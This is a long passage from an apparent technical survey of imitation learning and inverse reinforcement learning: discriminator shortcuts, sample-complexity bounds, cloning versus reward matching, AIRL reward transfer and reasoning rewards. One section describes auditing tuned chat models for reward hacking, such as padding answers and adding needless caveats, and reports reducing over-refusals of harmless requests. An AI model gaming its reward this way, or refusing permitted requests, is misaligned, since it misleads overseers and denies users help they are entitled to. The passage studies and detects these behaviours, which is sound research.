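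Sohm and colleagues don't conclude that the narrow range caused the poor play. The expert's commands never exceeded 0.2 metres per second, while the learner's were at its limit of 1 metre per second on 99.65% of steps, so the discriminator may have used speed as a shortcut. But its accuracy was only 55% to 60%, when speed alone should have identified nearly every step. Testing the discriminator on a matched pair that differs only in speed would help to settle whether it used this shortcut. Comparing any change in score with the change from a real improvement also helps, as with the 9.19 for bullets and the 3.65 for a better answer.

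Passing these tests before training isn't enough if the engineer has just removed a shortcut. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a human-preference reward with an added penalty for length. Its answers became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither problem appeared without the penalty.

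Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a repair fixed the problem or moved it to another feature, even if the true reward is known. None of the 30 published repairs they reviewed came with enough evidence to tell. The engineer therefore has to train a policy on the repaired reward, or at least use the reward to select among many answers, and then measure several features of the output.

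### What a restricted reward can't see

The simplest way to remove a shortcut is to leave the feature out of the reward model's input. This helped VARL with stories and PARED with length, but the reward then can't detect anything that goes wrong with the missing feature. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves a severe version of this problem. If an optimiser has limited resources and its objective increases with some attributes but omits others that matter, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, provided the optimisation converges. The problem should be less extreme for a refitted imitation reward, because the pressure on each included feature stops once the learner matches the expert. But the reward still doesn't stop the learner from neglecting omitted features if that makes the match easier.

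Including every feature can be worse than leaving some out. Arbital's *Against mimicry* describes a person who stacks blocks in 3 seconds on 95% of attempts and knocks them over on the other 5%. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack them. If the discriminator's input includes the time, it can identify every slow success as the robot's and give it a D of 0. The robot's failures look just like the person's, so they score about 0.05 even if the robot fails every time. The robot therefore gets more reward by always knocking the blocks over than by stacking them.

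Leaving time out of the discriminator's input fixes this, because a slow success then looks like any other success. A robot that took an hour to succeed would also get a high reward, so the engineer should keep measuring time separately and set a limit if speed matters.

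## What the method guarantees and how many demonstrations it needs

Even with a sound reward model, an engineer needs to know how far the finished learner could fall short of the expert. The standard guarantee takes one line to prove. Let E(r) be the expert's average total reward under a reward r, let L(r) be the learner's, and suppose that

E(r) − L(r) ≤ ε for every reward r in the class that training searches.

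If the true reward is in that class, the inequality applies to it, so the learner's true performance is at most ε below the expert's. This holds even if nobody knows which reward in the class is the true one, and even if the final reward model does not resemble it.

Suppose training has brought the learner in the running example to 0.65, 0.27 and 0.08 for a, b and c, compared with the expert's 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. If the class contains every reward between 0 and 1, the largest gap in expected reward is 0.05, which occurs when a has a reward of 1 and the others have 0. If the true rewards are 1, 0.4 and 0, the expert earns 0.80 and the learner 0.758, a shortfall of 0.042, which is within the bound of 0.05.

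### When the true reward is outside the class

Now suppose every reward in the class gives a and b the same score, perhaps because the reward model's inputs record only that c is wrong and the other two are right. A learner that gives a, b and c with probabilities 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05 then has the same expected score as the expert under every reward in the class, so ε is zero. If the true reward is 1 for a and 0 for the others, the expert earns 0.70 and the learner 0.10, a gap that can't be measured with any reward in the class.

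The failure is milder if the class contains a good approximation. Suppose some reward in the class is within δ of the true reward for every answer. Substituting it for the true reward can change the expert's average by up to δ and the learner's by up to δ, so the shortfall is at most ε + 2δ. If the true rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0, the class contains the reward with values 0.95, 0.95 and 0, so δ is 0.05. The same learner then falls short by 0.06, and the bound is 0.10. In a task with T steps and an error of up to δ at each step, the 2δ term becomes 2δT.

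### Finding the widest gap and closing it

The guarantee also depends on finding the reward that gives the widest gap between the expert and the learner. Training may stop at a reward that shows only a small gap when another reward in the class would show a large one. The convergence theorems for neural-network rewards don't rule this out, because most of them guarantee only convergence to a stationary point.

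The policy must then be able to close the gap. In their account of the game, Wu and colleagues assume that the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) studies what happens without that assumption, for example when a robot's body or sensors differ from a person's. Such a learner can't avoid some mistakes, and it needs to practise in the environment to find out which ones are serious. The one-line proof still holds, but ε may stay large however long training runs.

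### Sampling error and the size of the class

Training estimates E(r) from a limited number of demonstrations. Learner samples are usually cheap to produce, so the demonstrations are the main source of sampling error. For total rewards between 0 and 1, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits this error. With 95% confidence, the error is at most

√(log(40M)/(2n))

for all M rewards in a class at once, where n is the number of demonstrations.

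| Rewards in the class | Error with 100 demonstrations | Demonstrations for an error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 738 |
| 1,000 | 0.23 | 2,120 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.30 | 3,501 |

Each thousandfold increase in the class size M adds about 1,380 demonstrations, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of M. Halving the error takes four times as many demonstrations.

This sampling error counts twice, because the learner may match a misleading sample instead of the expert, and the engineer measures the gap on that same sample. With perfect policy training, the true shortfall is therefore at most twice the sampling error, plus 2δ if the class only approximates the true reward. The next table compares a small class whose nearest reward is off by 0.05 with a large class that contains the true reward.

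| Demonstrations | Bound with 1,000 rewards, δ = 0.05 | Bound with 1,000,000 rewards, δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

The small class has the better bound with 100 demonstrations, and the large one is better from 1,000 upwards.

A neural network can represent infinitely many rewards, so theorists replace M with a covering number, the smallest number of rewards needed so that every reward in the class is close to one of them. For a weighted sum of features, the logarithm of this number grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. If only the range of the rewards is limited, a reward can memorise the demonstrations, and even a perfect copy of the expert could show a gap of 1 if its answers never repeat the recorded ones. Limits such as spectral normalisation help by ruling out such rewards.

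Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable expert possible, and most experts are steadier than that. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, prove a bound that uses the variance σ² of the expert's total reward from one run to the next. Apart from constants and smaller logarithmic factors, the number of demonstrations needed is

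σ² log M/ε² + log M/ε.

With log M at 10 and ε at 0.05, this gives 1,200 demonstrations for the largest possible variance, 0.25, and 240 for a variance of 0.01. In some tasks, every imitation algorithm needs on the order of σ²/ε² demonstrations, even if it can practise in the environment, so practice can't always make up for having too few.

### Faster rates from 2026

Two analyses from 2026 prove that the error shrinks as 1/n, so halving it takes only twice the data, but neither measures error as the shortfall in reward.

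Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, add a KL penalty on the policy and reduce the reward gap by a penalty on the average squared reward. With N demonstrations and K practice episodes, the regularised gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/N + 1/K, ignoring logarithmic factors, even if the expert acts randomly.

The running example shows how the regularised gap differs from the ordinary gap. Rewards now range from −0.5 to 0.5 instead of from 0 to 1, which doesn't change the ordinary gap. The reward penalty has a strength of 1, divided equally between expert and learner behaviour, and there is no KL penalty. The trained learner then has an ordinary gap of 0.05 and a regularised gap of 0.0095. Moving it halfway to the expert halves the ordinary gap to 0.025 but cuts the regularised gap to 0.0026, about a quarter of its previous value. The regularised gap can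 therefore shrink as 1/N while the ordinary gap shrinks only as 1/√N. Zhou and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict the lower bounds for ordinary imitation.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study entropy-regularised rewards that are weighted sums of features. They measure the KL divergence between the expert's whole trajectories and the learner's. With n demonstrations, this divergence exceeds the lowest that such rewards allow by an amount that falls as 1/n, even if none of them explains the expert exactly. The divergence also needs converting to total variation distance, since a divergence of 0.02 still allows a distance of 0.10.

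They also show that the maximum-likelihood and minimax forms of reward fitting are equivalent with unlimited data. With a finite sample, the two forms remain equivalent if transitions are deterministic, as in text generation. If transitions are random, chance outcomes in the recorded trajectories add an extra term to the likelihood, which can create false optima, while the minimax form stays convex.

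### How errors grow with task length

*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy et al.) explains why two methods with the same measured error can perform very differently. Suppose an expert walks along a cliff edge for 100 steps without falling. A learner that falls can't get back up and loses 1 point for every remaining step. Two learners each have an average measured error of 0.001 per step.

- **Behaviour cloning** measures errors only in states the expert visits. A total error of 0.1 over 100 steps could all be in the first step, giving the learner a 10% chance of falling at once. The expected cost is 0.1 × 100, or 10 points.
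- **Reward matching** measures the learner's own trajectories. After an early fall, a good reward model penalises the learner at nearly every step. An average error of 0.001 therefore allows only a 0.1% chance of an early fall, with an expected cost of 0.1 points.

In general, the worst-case performance gap between the learner and the expert grows as εT² for cloning, as Ross and Bagnell found, but only as εT for reward matching. Both bounds are tight up to constant factors. They apply to any algorithm that solves the corresponding matching problem, so the linear bound holds for GAIL if its training succeeds.

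Letting the learner query the expert, as DAgger does, gives a bound of εHT, where H is how much reward the learner can lose from a single mistake if the expert takes over afterwards. H is small on a wide road, where the expert can steer back within a few steps, but close to T on the cliff, where the expert can't recover.

The linear bound is a weaker guarantee than it looks because its ε already includes the consequences of each mistake. A learner with a 0.1% chance of stepping off at every step loses about 4.9 points over 100 steps, so its average error under the reward model is 0.049 per step. To bring that average down to 0.001, the chance of stepping off must fall to about 0.002% per step. Swamy and colleagues conclude that neither reward matching nor querying the expert reliably solves tasks in which mistakes are permanent.

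Reward matching is also harder to optimise than cloning. The learner may have to search through whole trajectories, as in the binary tree, while cloning makes a separate choice at each step. In Swamy and colleagues' simulated robot tests, cloning performed as well as the expert given enough demonstrations, so compounding error was probably mild there. On HalfCheetah, their reward-matching method needed far fewer demonstrations than cloning.

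### The case for behaviour cloning

The quadratic penalty is a worst case for a given average error per step, but it doesn't show how small cloning can make that error. Let R be the largest possible total reward and |Π| the number of policies the learner can represent. With n demonstrations of T steps each, the classical analysis bounds the shortfall by about RT log|Π|/n. If each step can earn up to 1 point, R equals T and the bound grows as T².

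In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster and colleagues remove the factor of T for a deterministic expert by counting mistakes per trip instead of per step.

1. Let ρ be the chance that the learner disagrees with the expert at least once during a trip. A trip without a disagreement costs nothing, and any other costs at most R, so the shortfall is at most Rρ.
2. The learner and the expert follow the same path until they first disagree. The chance of a disagreement is therefore the same whether the expert or the learner is driving, and the change in states after a mistake no longer matters.
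3. The logarithmic loss, added up over a trip, is minus the log-probability of all the expert's actions on that trip. Minimising it is maximum likelihood for whole trips, and standard theory then makes ρ shrink in proportion to log|Π|/n.

With 95% confidence, the shortfall is at most 8R log(40|Π|)/n, where |Π| is the number of possible policies and n is the number of demonstrations. For 1,000 possible policies, about 1,700 demonstrations guarantee a shortfall of no more than 5% of R, however long the task is.

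The result requires that the learner can represent the expert and uses largely the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does. If each step has a separate rule, log|Π| grows with T and the quadratic penalty returns. For an expert that acts randomly, the error generally shrinks only as 1/√n, and with rewards at every step the number of demonstrations needed can again grow as T².

Foster and colleagues ran experiments with tasks of different lengths, using learners with the same architecture as the expert. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, longer tasks didn't noticeably increase the learner's shortfall as a share of the expert's reward. But when a language model had to close a sequence of open brackets in the right order, longer sequences made imitation worse. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert, which needs a more complex network for longer sequences.

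The argument is harder to apply to continuous actions, because a learner almost never reproduces a value such as a steering angle exactly. The chance of at least one disagreement is therefore close to 1, and step 1 gives no useful bound. Performance then depends on whether small errors fade or build up. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* attributes the exponential growth in error it found to feedback between the environment and an imperfect policy. It gives preliminary evidence that more complex policies may avoid the problem, and finds that demonstrations with good coverage of the states prevent it.

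*Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) assumes that the environment's value functions have a particular structure, instead of requiring the learner's policy class to contain the expert.

### When learning a reward needs fewer demonstrations

The 2025 bound from Li and colleagues depends on log M, the logarithm of the number of rewards in the class, where the cloning bound has log|Π|. They argue that a policy combines knowledge of what to aim for with knowledge of how the environment works. A reward learner needs demonstrations only to learn what to aim for, and can learn how the environment works by practising. If the class contains a single reward, the task becomes ordinary reinforcement learning and needs no demonstrations.

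When a deterministic expert acts in a random environment, cloning needs fewer demonstrations than reward matching if the target error is small enough. Cloning needs only the expert's action in each state, while reward matching must estimate how often the expert reaches each state, which depends partly on chance. Ignoring constants, cloning needs about log|Π|/ε demonstrations and reward matching about σ² log M/ε², plus a smaller term. Suppose log|Π| is 1,000, log M is 10 and σ² is 0.1. For an error of 0.05, cloning needs about 20,000 demonstrations and reward matching about 600, including the smaller term. With these values, cloning needs fewer demonstrations only when the target error is below about 0.001.

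Li and colleagues also tested a practical version of their method, which learns a model of the environment, on three simulated robots with 64 demonstrations per robot.

| Task | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | Their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,451 |
| Walker2d | 4,637 | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,170 |
| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 1,614 | 5,816 |

The results favour learning a reward, especially on Humanoid. GAIL used the same demonstrations there but scored less than a third as high as the method, so the difference probably comes largely from how well each method trained its policy. The averages cover only three training runs.

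### The objection that a reward adds no information

A reward model contains no information about the expert that wasn't already in the demonstrations. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that processing data can lose information about its source but can't create any. Samples from the learner add no information about the expert, because the expert didn't produce them.

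Practice helps a robot learn how its environment responds to its actions, though it adds no information about the expert. A language model doesn't get this benefit, because its state transitions are already known.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, make the objection precise for language models trained on human preferences. They prove that if the reward class and the policy class can express exactly the same preferences, fitting a reward and optimising it fully gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly. The same equivalence holds for demonstrations when the reward model can give any score to any answer, as shown in the maximum-likelihood section. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend it to restricted policy classes, if the possible rewards are a constant times log π for the policies π in the class.

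The two routes gave different results in practice when Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise text, using DPO as the optimiser for both. In the direct route, they trained the policy on human comparisons. In the other, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, sampled 25 new summaries per prompt, and ran DPO on the summaries the reward model scored highest and lowest. The second route's win rate, judged by GPT-4o, was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher across different amounts of preference data.

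Their explanation is that checking an answer can be simpler than producing one. In a maze, a reward has to identify the exit and the walls, while a policy has to pick the right turn at every junction. If neural networks learn simpler functions from fewer examples, the reward model will need fewer examples than the policy to become accurate. Reinforcement learning then restricts the search to policies that do well under a simple reward. This step adds computation but no information about people's preferences.

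Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the sampled summaries barely helped, so extra samples alone don't explain the gain. A reward model much smaller than the policy was nearly as good at choosing the best of several summaries, which fits the idea that summaries are easier to judge than to write.

They then made judging and writing similarly difficult, which should remove the advantage. With two-word summaries, the reward model improved the win rate by about one point at most. In another test, the true reward counted how many words matched a reference summary in the same order. Judging a summary then requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows the reference can copy it. The reward model brought no improvement in this test.

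These tests support the explanation, but they all involve summarising text, and the models learned from comparisons between summaries rather than from demonstrations. Learning from demonstrations may benefit less. When the reward model compares the expert's answers with the learner's, its ideal score is the logarithm of the density ratio. Recovering that ratio exactly requires knowing the expert's probability for every answer, which is as hard as learning the expert's policy. A reward model can reduce the number of demonstrations needed only if its design or training favours a simpler rule that still explains the expert's answers. In the Countdown puzzle, for example, it could learn to check that the numbers make 24.

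## What the finished reward means and where it can be reused

A contrastive score can be read as measuring either how typical a behaviour is of the expert compared with one particular learner, or how good the behaviour is by the expert's own aims. The two readings usually agree early in training but diverge as the learner improves. The difference matters little to someone who only wants the trained policy, but reusing the reward model to train a different robot or rank another model's answers requires a score that measures how good the behaviour is.

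### A score that ends up flat

Suppose the learner in the running example comes to give a, b and c with the same probabilities as the expert. The best discriminator then outputs 0.5 for every answer, so the log-odds are all zero and the score can't rank the answers. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) concludes that GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward for this reason.

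In practice, training stops slightly short of a perfect match. This can be worse than reaching one, because the final scores then depend on the learner's last small errors. The first three rows show the ideal log-odds against three learners, and the last row shows the maximum-likelihood reward.

| Comparison | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner at 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learner at 0.65, 0.27, 0.08 | 0.07 | −0.08 | −0.47 |
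| Learner at 0.74, 0.22, 0.04 | −0.06 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Fixed reference (the starting learner) | 1.25 | 0 | −2.40 |

The second and third learners are both very close to the expert, but their discriminators rank the answers in opposite orders. The maximum-likelihood reward keeps the same order because its reference policy never changes. An engineer using GAIL can get the same scores by saving samples from the starting learner and fitting a new discriminator against them after training.

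A fixed reference makes the score stable, but the score depends on which reference is used. If the reference gave the three answers probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, their scores would be −0.25, 1.02 and 1.61. Answer c would score highest, although the expert gives it only one time in twenty. Policy training must use the same reference as the score, as in the maximum-likelihood section. A different model that starts at 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60 and trains on the scores in the last row, with β at 1, ends at 0.50, 0.43 and 0.08, which is closer to the expert's probabilities but doesn't match them.

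### What behaviour can't identify

Many rewards explain the same behaviour, so knowing the expert's policy perfectly doesn't fully determine the reward. As earlier sections showed, adding a constant to the reward usually doesn't change the policy. The scale is also unknown unless we know how strongly the expert responds to reward, since doubling both the reward and β gives the same policy.

Potential-based shaping is a bigger problem. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ assigns any number to each state. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this never changes the optimal policy, and that no other added term has this guarantee when the transitions are unknown.

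The commute from the first section illustrates the danger if γ is 1, the ring road has a potential of 20 and every other state has a potential of 0.

| Choice | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| First junction, ring road | −10 | 10 |
| First junction, straight on | −5 | −5 |
| Ring road, exit | −5 | −25 |
| Square, left or right | −20 | −20 |

Both rewards give −15 for the ring-road trip and −25 for a trip through the centre. Suppose roadworks divert ring-road drivers to the square after the same 10 minutes. Their trip then takes 30 minutes, so driving directly through the centre is better. The shaped reward still adds 20 points for choosing the ring road. This makes the diverted trip worth −10 and the direct one −25, so a learner trained on the shaped reward takes the diverted trip.

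Watching the driver during the roadworks would help identify the reward. If the driver goes straight on, we can rule out every potential above 5 for the ring road. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* proves that, for an entropy-regularised expert, demonstrations from sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant.

Language models avoid this danger because their transitions never change. If the whole answer is treated as one action, only the reward's scale and a constant for each prompt remain unknown. If each token is treated as an action, shaping can also move credit from one token to another, so individual token scores need careful interpretation.

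### Splitting the discriminator

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the method that Fu and colleagues propose, deals with both the flat score and the shaping. It trains a classifier as GAIL does, but gives it a fixed form much like the one in rePIRL's proof:

D = exp(f)/(exp(f) + π(u | s)).

Here π is the learner's policy, so the network learns only f. When the learner matches the expert, D is 0.5 for every action, which requires exp(f) to equal the expert's probability of that action. In the running example, f still differs between actions, ending at −0.36 for a, −1.39 for b and −3.00 for c.

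This f is still a poor reward for a new environment, because it scores each action by how often the expert chose it in the old one. During the roadworks it would still favour the ring road. AIRL therefore splits f again:

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Here g is the reward and h accounts for the shaping. The policy trains on the discriminator's log-odds, which equal f − log π(u | s). After training, the engineer discards h and keeps g for use elsewhere.

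The theory behind the split assumes that the true reward and g depend only on the state, and that transitions are deterministic. Under these assumptions, f at the optimum equals r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the true reward and V is the value of a state. If the states are also well connected, g recovers r and h recovers V, each up to a constant. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and chains of links must join every pair. Fu and colleagues also prove that a learned reward can be right under all possible transitions only if it depends on the state alone.

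Many tasks don't meet these conditions. The time from the first junction depends on the road the driver chooses, so the commute's reward isn't state-only unless somebody redefines the states. If a language model's whole answer counts as one action, the state is the prompt, and a state-only reward would give every answer to a given prompt the same score.

The method worked well where its conditions nearly held. In random environments with 16 states, state-only AIRL recovered the true reward. A version that could also use actions recovered a shaped reward, and its policy was only slightly better than random under new transitions. In a maze whose wall moved after the reward was learned, only the state-only version consistently reached the goal.

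In a harder test, Fu and colleagues learned a reward from a simulated healthy four-legged ant, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. The policy trained on the state-only reward scored 130, compared with 316 for training on the true reward and −59 for the policy GAIL had learned on the healthy ant. The disabled ant learned to turn and crawl on its hind legs, a movement absent from the demonstrations. However, restricting the reward to states lowered performance on HalfCheetah when the environment stayed the same. State-only AIRL scored 892 there, while the version that could use actions scored 1,840 and the expert 1,811.

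Later studies often found that AIRL's rewards transferred badly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attribute part of this to soft actor-critic, which adds an entropy bonus when it trains the policy. They prove that the recovered reward then contains an extra term that depends on the expert's behaviour in the original environment. The proof assumes an expert who maximises reward without an entropy bonus, so the extra term comes from a mismatch between the expert's objective and the learner's. They advise recovering the reward with proximal policy optimisation, which doesn't require the bonus, and using soft actor-critic only in the new environment.

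Zhang and colleagues also found that the linking condition isn't sufficient. Suppose the middle of three states leads to any of the three at random, whatever the expert does, and the other two lead only to themselves. All three states are linked, but the expert's choices can't reveal which outcome is better. They propose a condition on the rank of the transition matrix instead, but that isn't sufficient either. Three states in a ring, where every action leads to the next state, satisfy it, yet the expert's choices have no effect, so every reward explains them equally well.

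Transfer is also hard to measure. Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, point out that judging a reward by the policy trained on it can't distinguish a bad reward from a failed training run. They instead build a series of steadily better policies, from rejected behaviour up to the expert, and check whether the reward ranks them in that order, which requires no policy training on the reward being tested. But the expert is always at the top of the series, so a reward gets no credit for correctly scoring better behaviour above the expert's.

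### A reasoning reward used three ways

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025; revised May 2026) tests whether one learned reward can train a language model, choose among its answers and locate its mistakes. Despite its name, the method, R-AIRL, uses an ordinary classifier without AIRL's split, and keeps the score useful by changing the labels.

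The positive examples are the expert's reasoning and any learner reasoning that reaches the expert's final answer. The negative examples are learner reasoning that reaches a different answer and copies of the expert's reasoning with deliberate errors. For arithmetic, the errors include reversed signs and altered numbers. For the other tasks, a ChatGPT model wrote plausible arguments for wrong options. Some negatives therefore resemble the expert's reasoning, and some positives resemble the learner's. The two classes still differ if the learner comes to match the expert, so the score need not become the same for all reasoning.

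The classifier scores individual tokens, and its log-odds are the reward. The sparse version trains on the last token, the interval version on every fifteenth token, and the dense version on all tokens. The tests were GSM8K (school arithmetic), MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) and MedReason (medical exam questions). The table gives the percentage of new questions each model answered correctly on one try.

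| Task | Model | Supervised | R-AIRL, sparse | R-AIRL, interval | Correctness reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5 7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3 4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama 3.1 8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3 4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 53.5 | 57.1 |
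| MedReason | Qwen2.5 7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 66.3 | 69.2 |
| MedReason | Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 76.3 | 82.8 |
| MedReason | Qwen3 4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 71.8 |

Sparse R-AIRL beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of the nine rows, but only the arithmetic gains are clearly larger than the margins of error (about ±2 points). The comparison doesn't include the untrained models, so some of the arithmetic gain may come from supervised fine-tuning making the models worse. The dense version was unstable, and its Qwen2.5 model scored only 38.4% on GSM8K. Reinforcement learning with an exact correctness check beat R-AIRL in every row.

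Fanconi and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question and kept the one with the highest average reward. This beat a random choice in 26 of 27 settings. The unstable dense model gained the most, 17.4 points, but still ended at 55.7%, below supervised fine-tuning. The transfer test is more useful evidence that the reward can be reused. In that test, rewards trained with Llama or Qwen3 on each of the three tasks ranked answers from a supervised Qwen2.5 model. All 18 combinations improved on a random choice, by 1.9 to 13.0 points.

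For the third use, they inserted one error into each of a set of correct arithmetic solutions and predicted that it was where the reward dropped most. The best model was within seven tokens of the error 86.1% of the time, but chance would give about 56%. The result is more impressive on a stricter measure, with the dense Llama reward within one token 65.8% of the time, against about 12% by chance. The training data contained the same kinds of errors as the test, so finding a model's natural mistakes may be harder.

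An experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model shows how much the labels matter. When the labels recorded only who wrote the reasoning, a correct solution outscored a wrong one 62% of the time, and the trained policy answered 31% of questions correctly. Adding agreement with the expert's answer to the labels raised these figures to 77% and 56%. Adding deliberate errors raised the first figure to as much as 85% but left the policy's accuracy about the same. R-AIRL's reward is therefore closer to a measure of good reasoning than an ordinary discriminator is, but it relies on the expert's final answers as an answer key, which is unavailable for tasks without short, comparable answers.

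### Auditing a tuned model

Sometimes the engineer wants to know how one model differs from another. Developers often tune chat models on a reward learned from human preferences, and the tuned model may exploit flaws in that reward, for example by padding its answers. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) looks for this behaviour, known as reward hacking, by treating the tuned model as the expert and the untuned model as a fixed comparison.

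For each prompt, the reward model receives one answer from the tuned model and four from the baseline, and learns to pick out the tuned model's answer. If an answer has probability p under the tuned model and q under the baseline, the chance that it came from the tuned model is proportional to p/q, because the product of all five answers' baseline probabilities is the same whichever one came from the tuned model. With the running example's probabilities and the five answers a, b, c, c and c, the chances are 73% for a, 21% for b and 2% for each c. The best score is again log(p/q), and Beigi and colleagues prove that the data determine it up to a constant for each prompt.

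They tested this on Llama 2 7B models that they had tuned on five known reward models. The rank correlation between the recovered and original rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. (The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum, which doesn't match its detailed results.) They then trained new policies on the recovered rewards. GPT-4 judged these policies nearly equal to the original tuned models, preferring the new policies' answers 46% to 49% of the time.

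The next step uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a small number of active features, to break the recovered reward for each answer into a sum of feature contributions. The method treats features as suspect if they contribute unusually much on known examples of hacking. For a model with a length bias, it found 22 suspect features, including ones for restating a point and adding needless caveats.

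The combined contribution of the suspect features separated hacked answers from others with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91 across three kinds of hacking, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the original reward and 0.58 to 0.79 for simple rules. Retraining with a penalty on these features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2% and raised correct refusals of harmful ones from 89.8% to 91.2%.

However, the method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the kind of hacking it is meant to detect, so it is less useful for finding unexpected kinds. A classifier trained directly on those examples would be a fairer comparison than the original reward, but the detection results don't include one. Using a fixed baseline also limits what an audit can find. If the baseline already padded its answers as much as the tuned model does, p/q is 1 for padding, and padding has no effect on the recovered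 reward.

### Whether the learner can surpass the expert

An objective that only rewards matching the expert gives the learner no reason to do better. If the true rewards for a, b and c are 1, 0.4 and 0, the expert earns 0.80 on average and a learner that always answers a earns 1. But the expert does not always answer a, so refitting the reward lowers the score of a and pushes the learner back towards b and c.

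A learner can improve further if the engineer freezes the reward and optimises it harder. In the maximum-likelihood section, cutting β from 1 to 0.5 made the learner give answer a 91% of the time, which would earn 0.94 here. This works because the expert's most common answer is also the best. Similarly, if an expert picks the right action 90% of the time and the reference is uniform, the same change in β raises the learner to 99%. But if the expert takes a wrong turn 60% of the time, the learner takes it 69% of the time. Harder optimisation reduces occasional mistakes but strengthens habitual ones, and the demonstrations alone don't show whether the expert's most common choice is a mistake.

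The extra information must come from another source. D-REX assumes that noise makes behaviour worse, and VARL uses a test of correctness. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses several imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared limit on how far they fall short of the best possible return. It keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits.

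Suppose one demonstrator gives *a* and *b* equally often, and another gives *a* and *c* equally often. The true reward is 1 for *a* and 0 for the others, so each demonstrator averages 0.5 less than the best possible reward, and 0.5 is the declared limit on this shortfall. The first demonstrator alone would allow a reward of 1 for *b* and 0 for the others. The second rules it out, because that demonstrator's shortfall would be 1. Some wrong rewards still fit both demonstrators, such as 0 for *a*, 2/3 for *b* and 1/3 for *c*, so the method picks the reward that most separates the demonstrators' average from a weak baseline. With a uniform baseline, this gives 1 to *a* and 0 to the others, so a learner trained on it would do better than either demonstrator.

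Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees about the surviving rewards, both assuming that the declared limits don't exclude the true reward. If a mixture of the demonstrators is close to optimal and their limits are small, the optimal policy is nearly optimal under every surviving reward. The second guarantee requires that each badly wrong reward would put at least one demonstrator over their limit, so demonstrators who are good at different things can be enough together, even if none is close to optimal. An engineer can't check this requirement in advance because it depends on the unknown optimal policy.

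The idea was tested in a grid with 20 hidden portals, where each demonstrator knew only one. The table shows how far the optimal policy fell short under the recovered reward, so zero is ideal.

| Demonstrators | Their method | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

Maximum entropy barely improved because it fits the demonstrators' combined habits, and most of them missed most of the portals.

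In a language-model test, each of five demonstrators could use one arithmetic tool and made dummy calls in place of the others. With all five, the recovered reward ranked the optimal answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time. Across one to five demonstrators, this method averaged 70% and maximum entropy 32%. Kim and colleagues did not train a language model on this reward, so the test doesn't show that a learner would surpass its demonstrators.

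The declared limits are hard to set in practice, because limits that are too strict exclude the true reward and ones that are too loose exclude almost nothing. When nobody knows the right values, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance on separate validation data. This requires some measure of quality besides the demonstrations.
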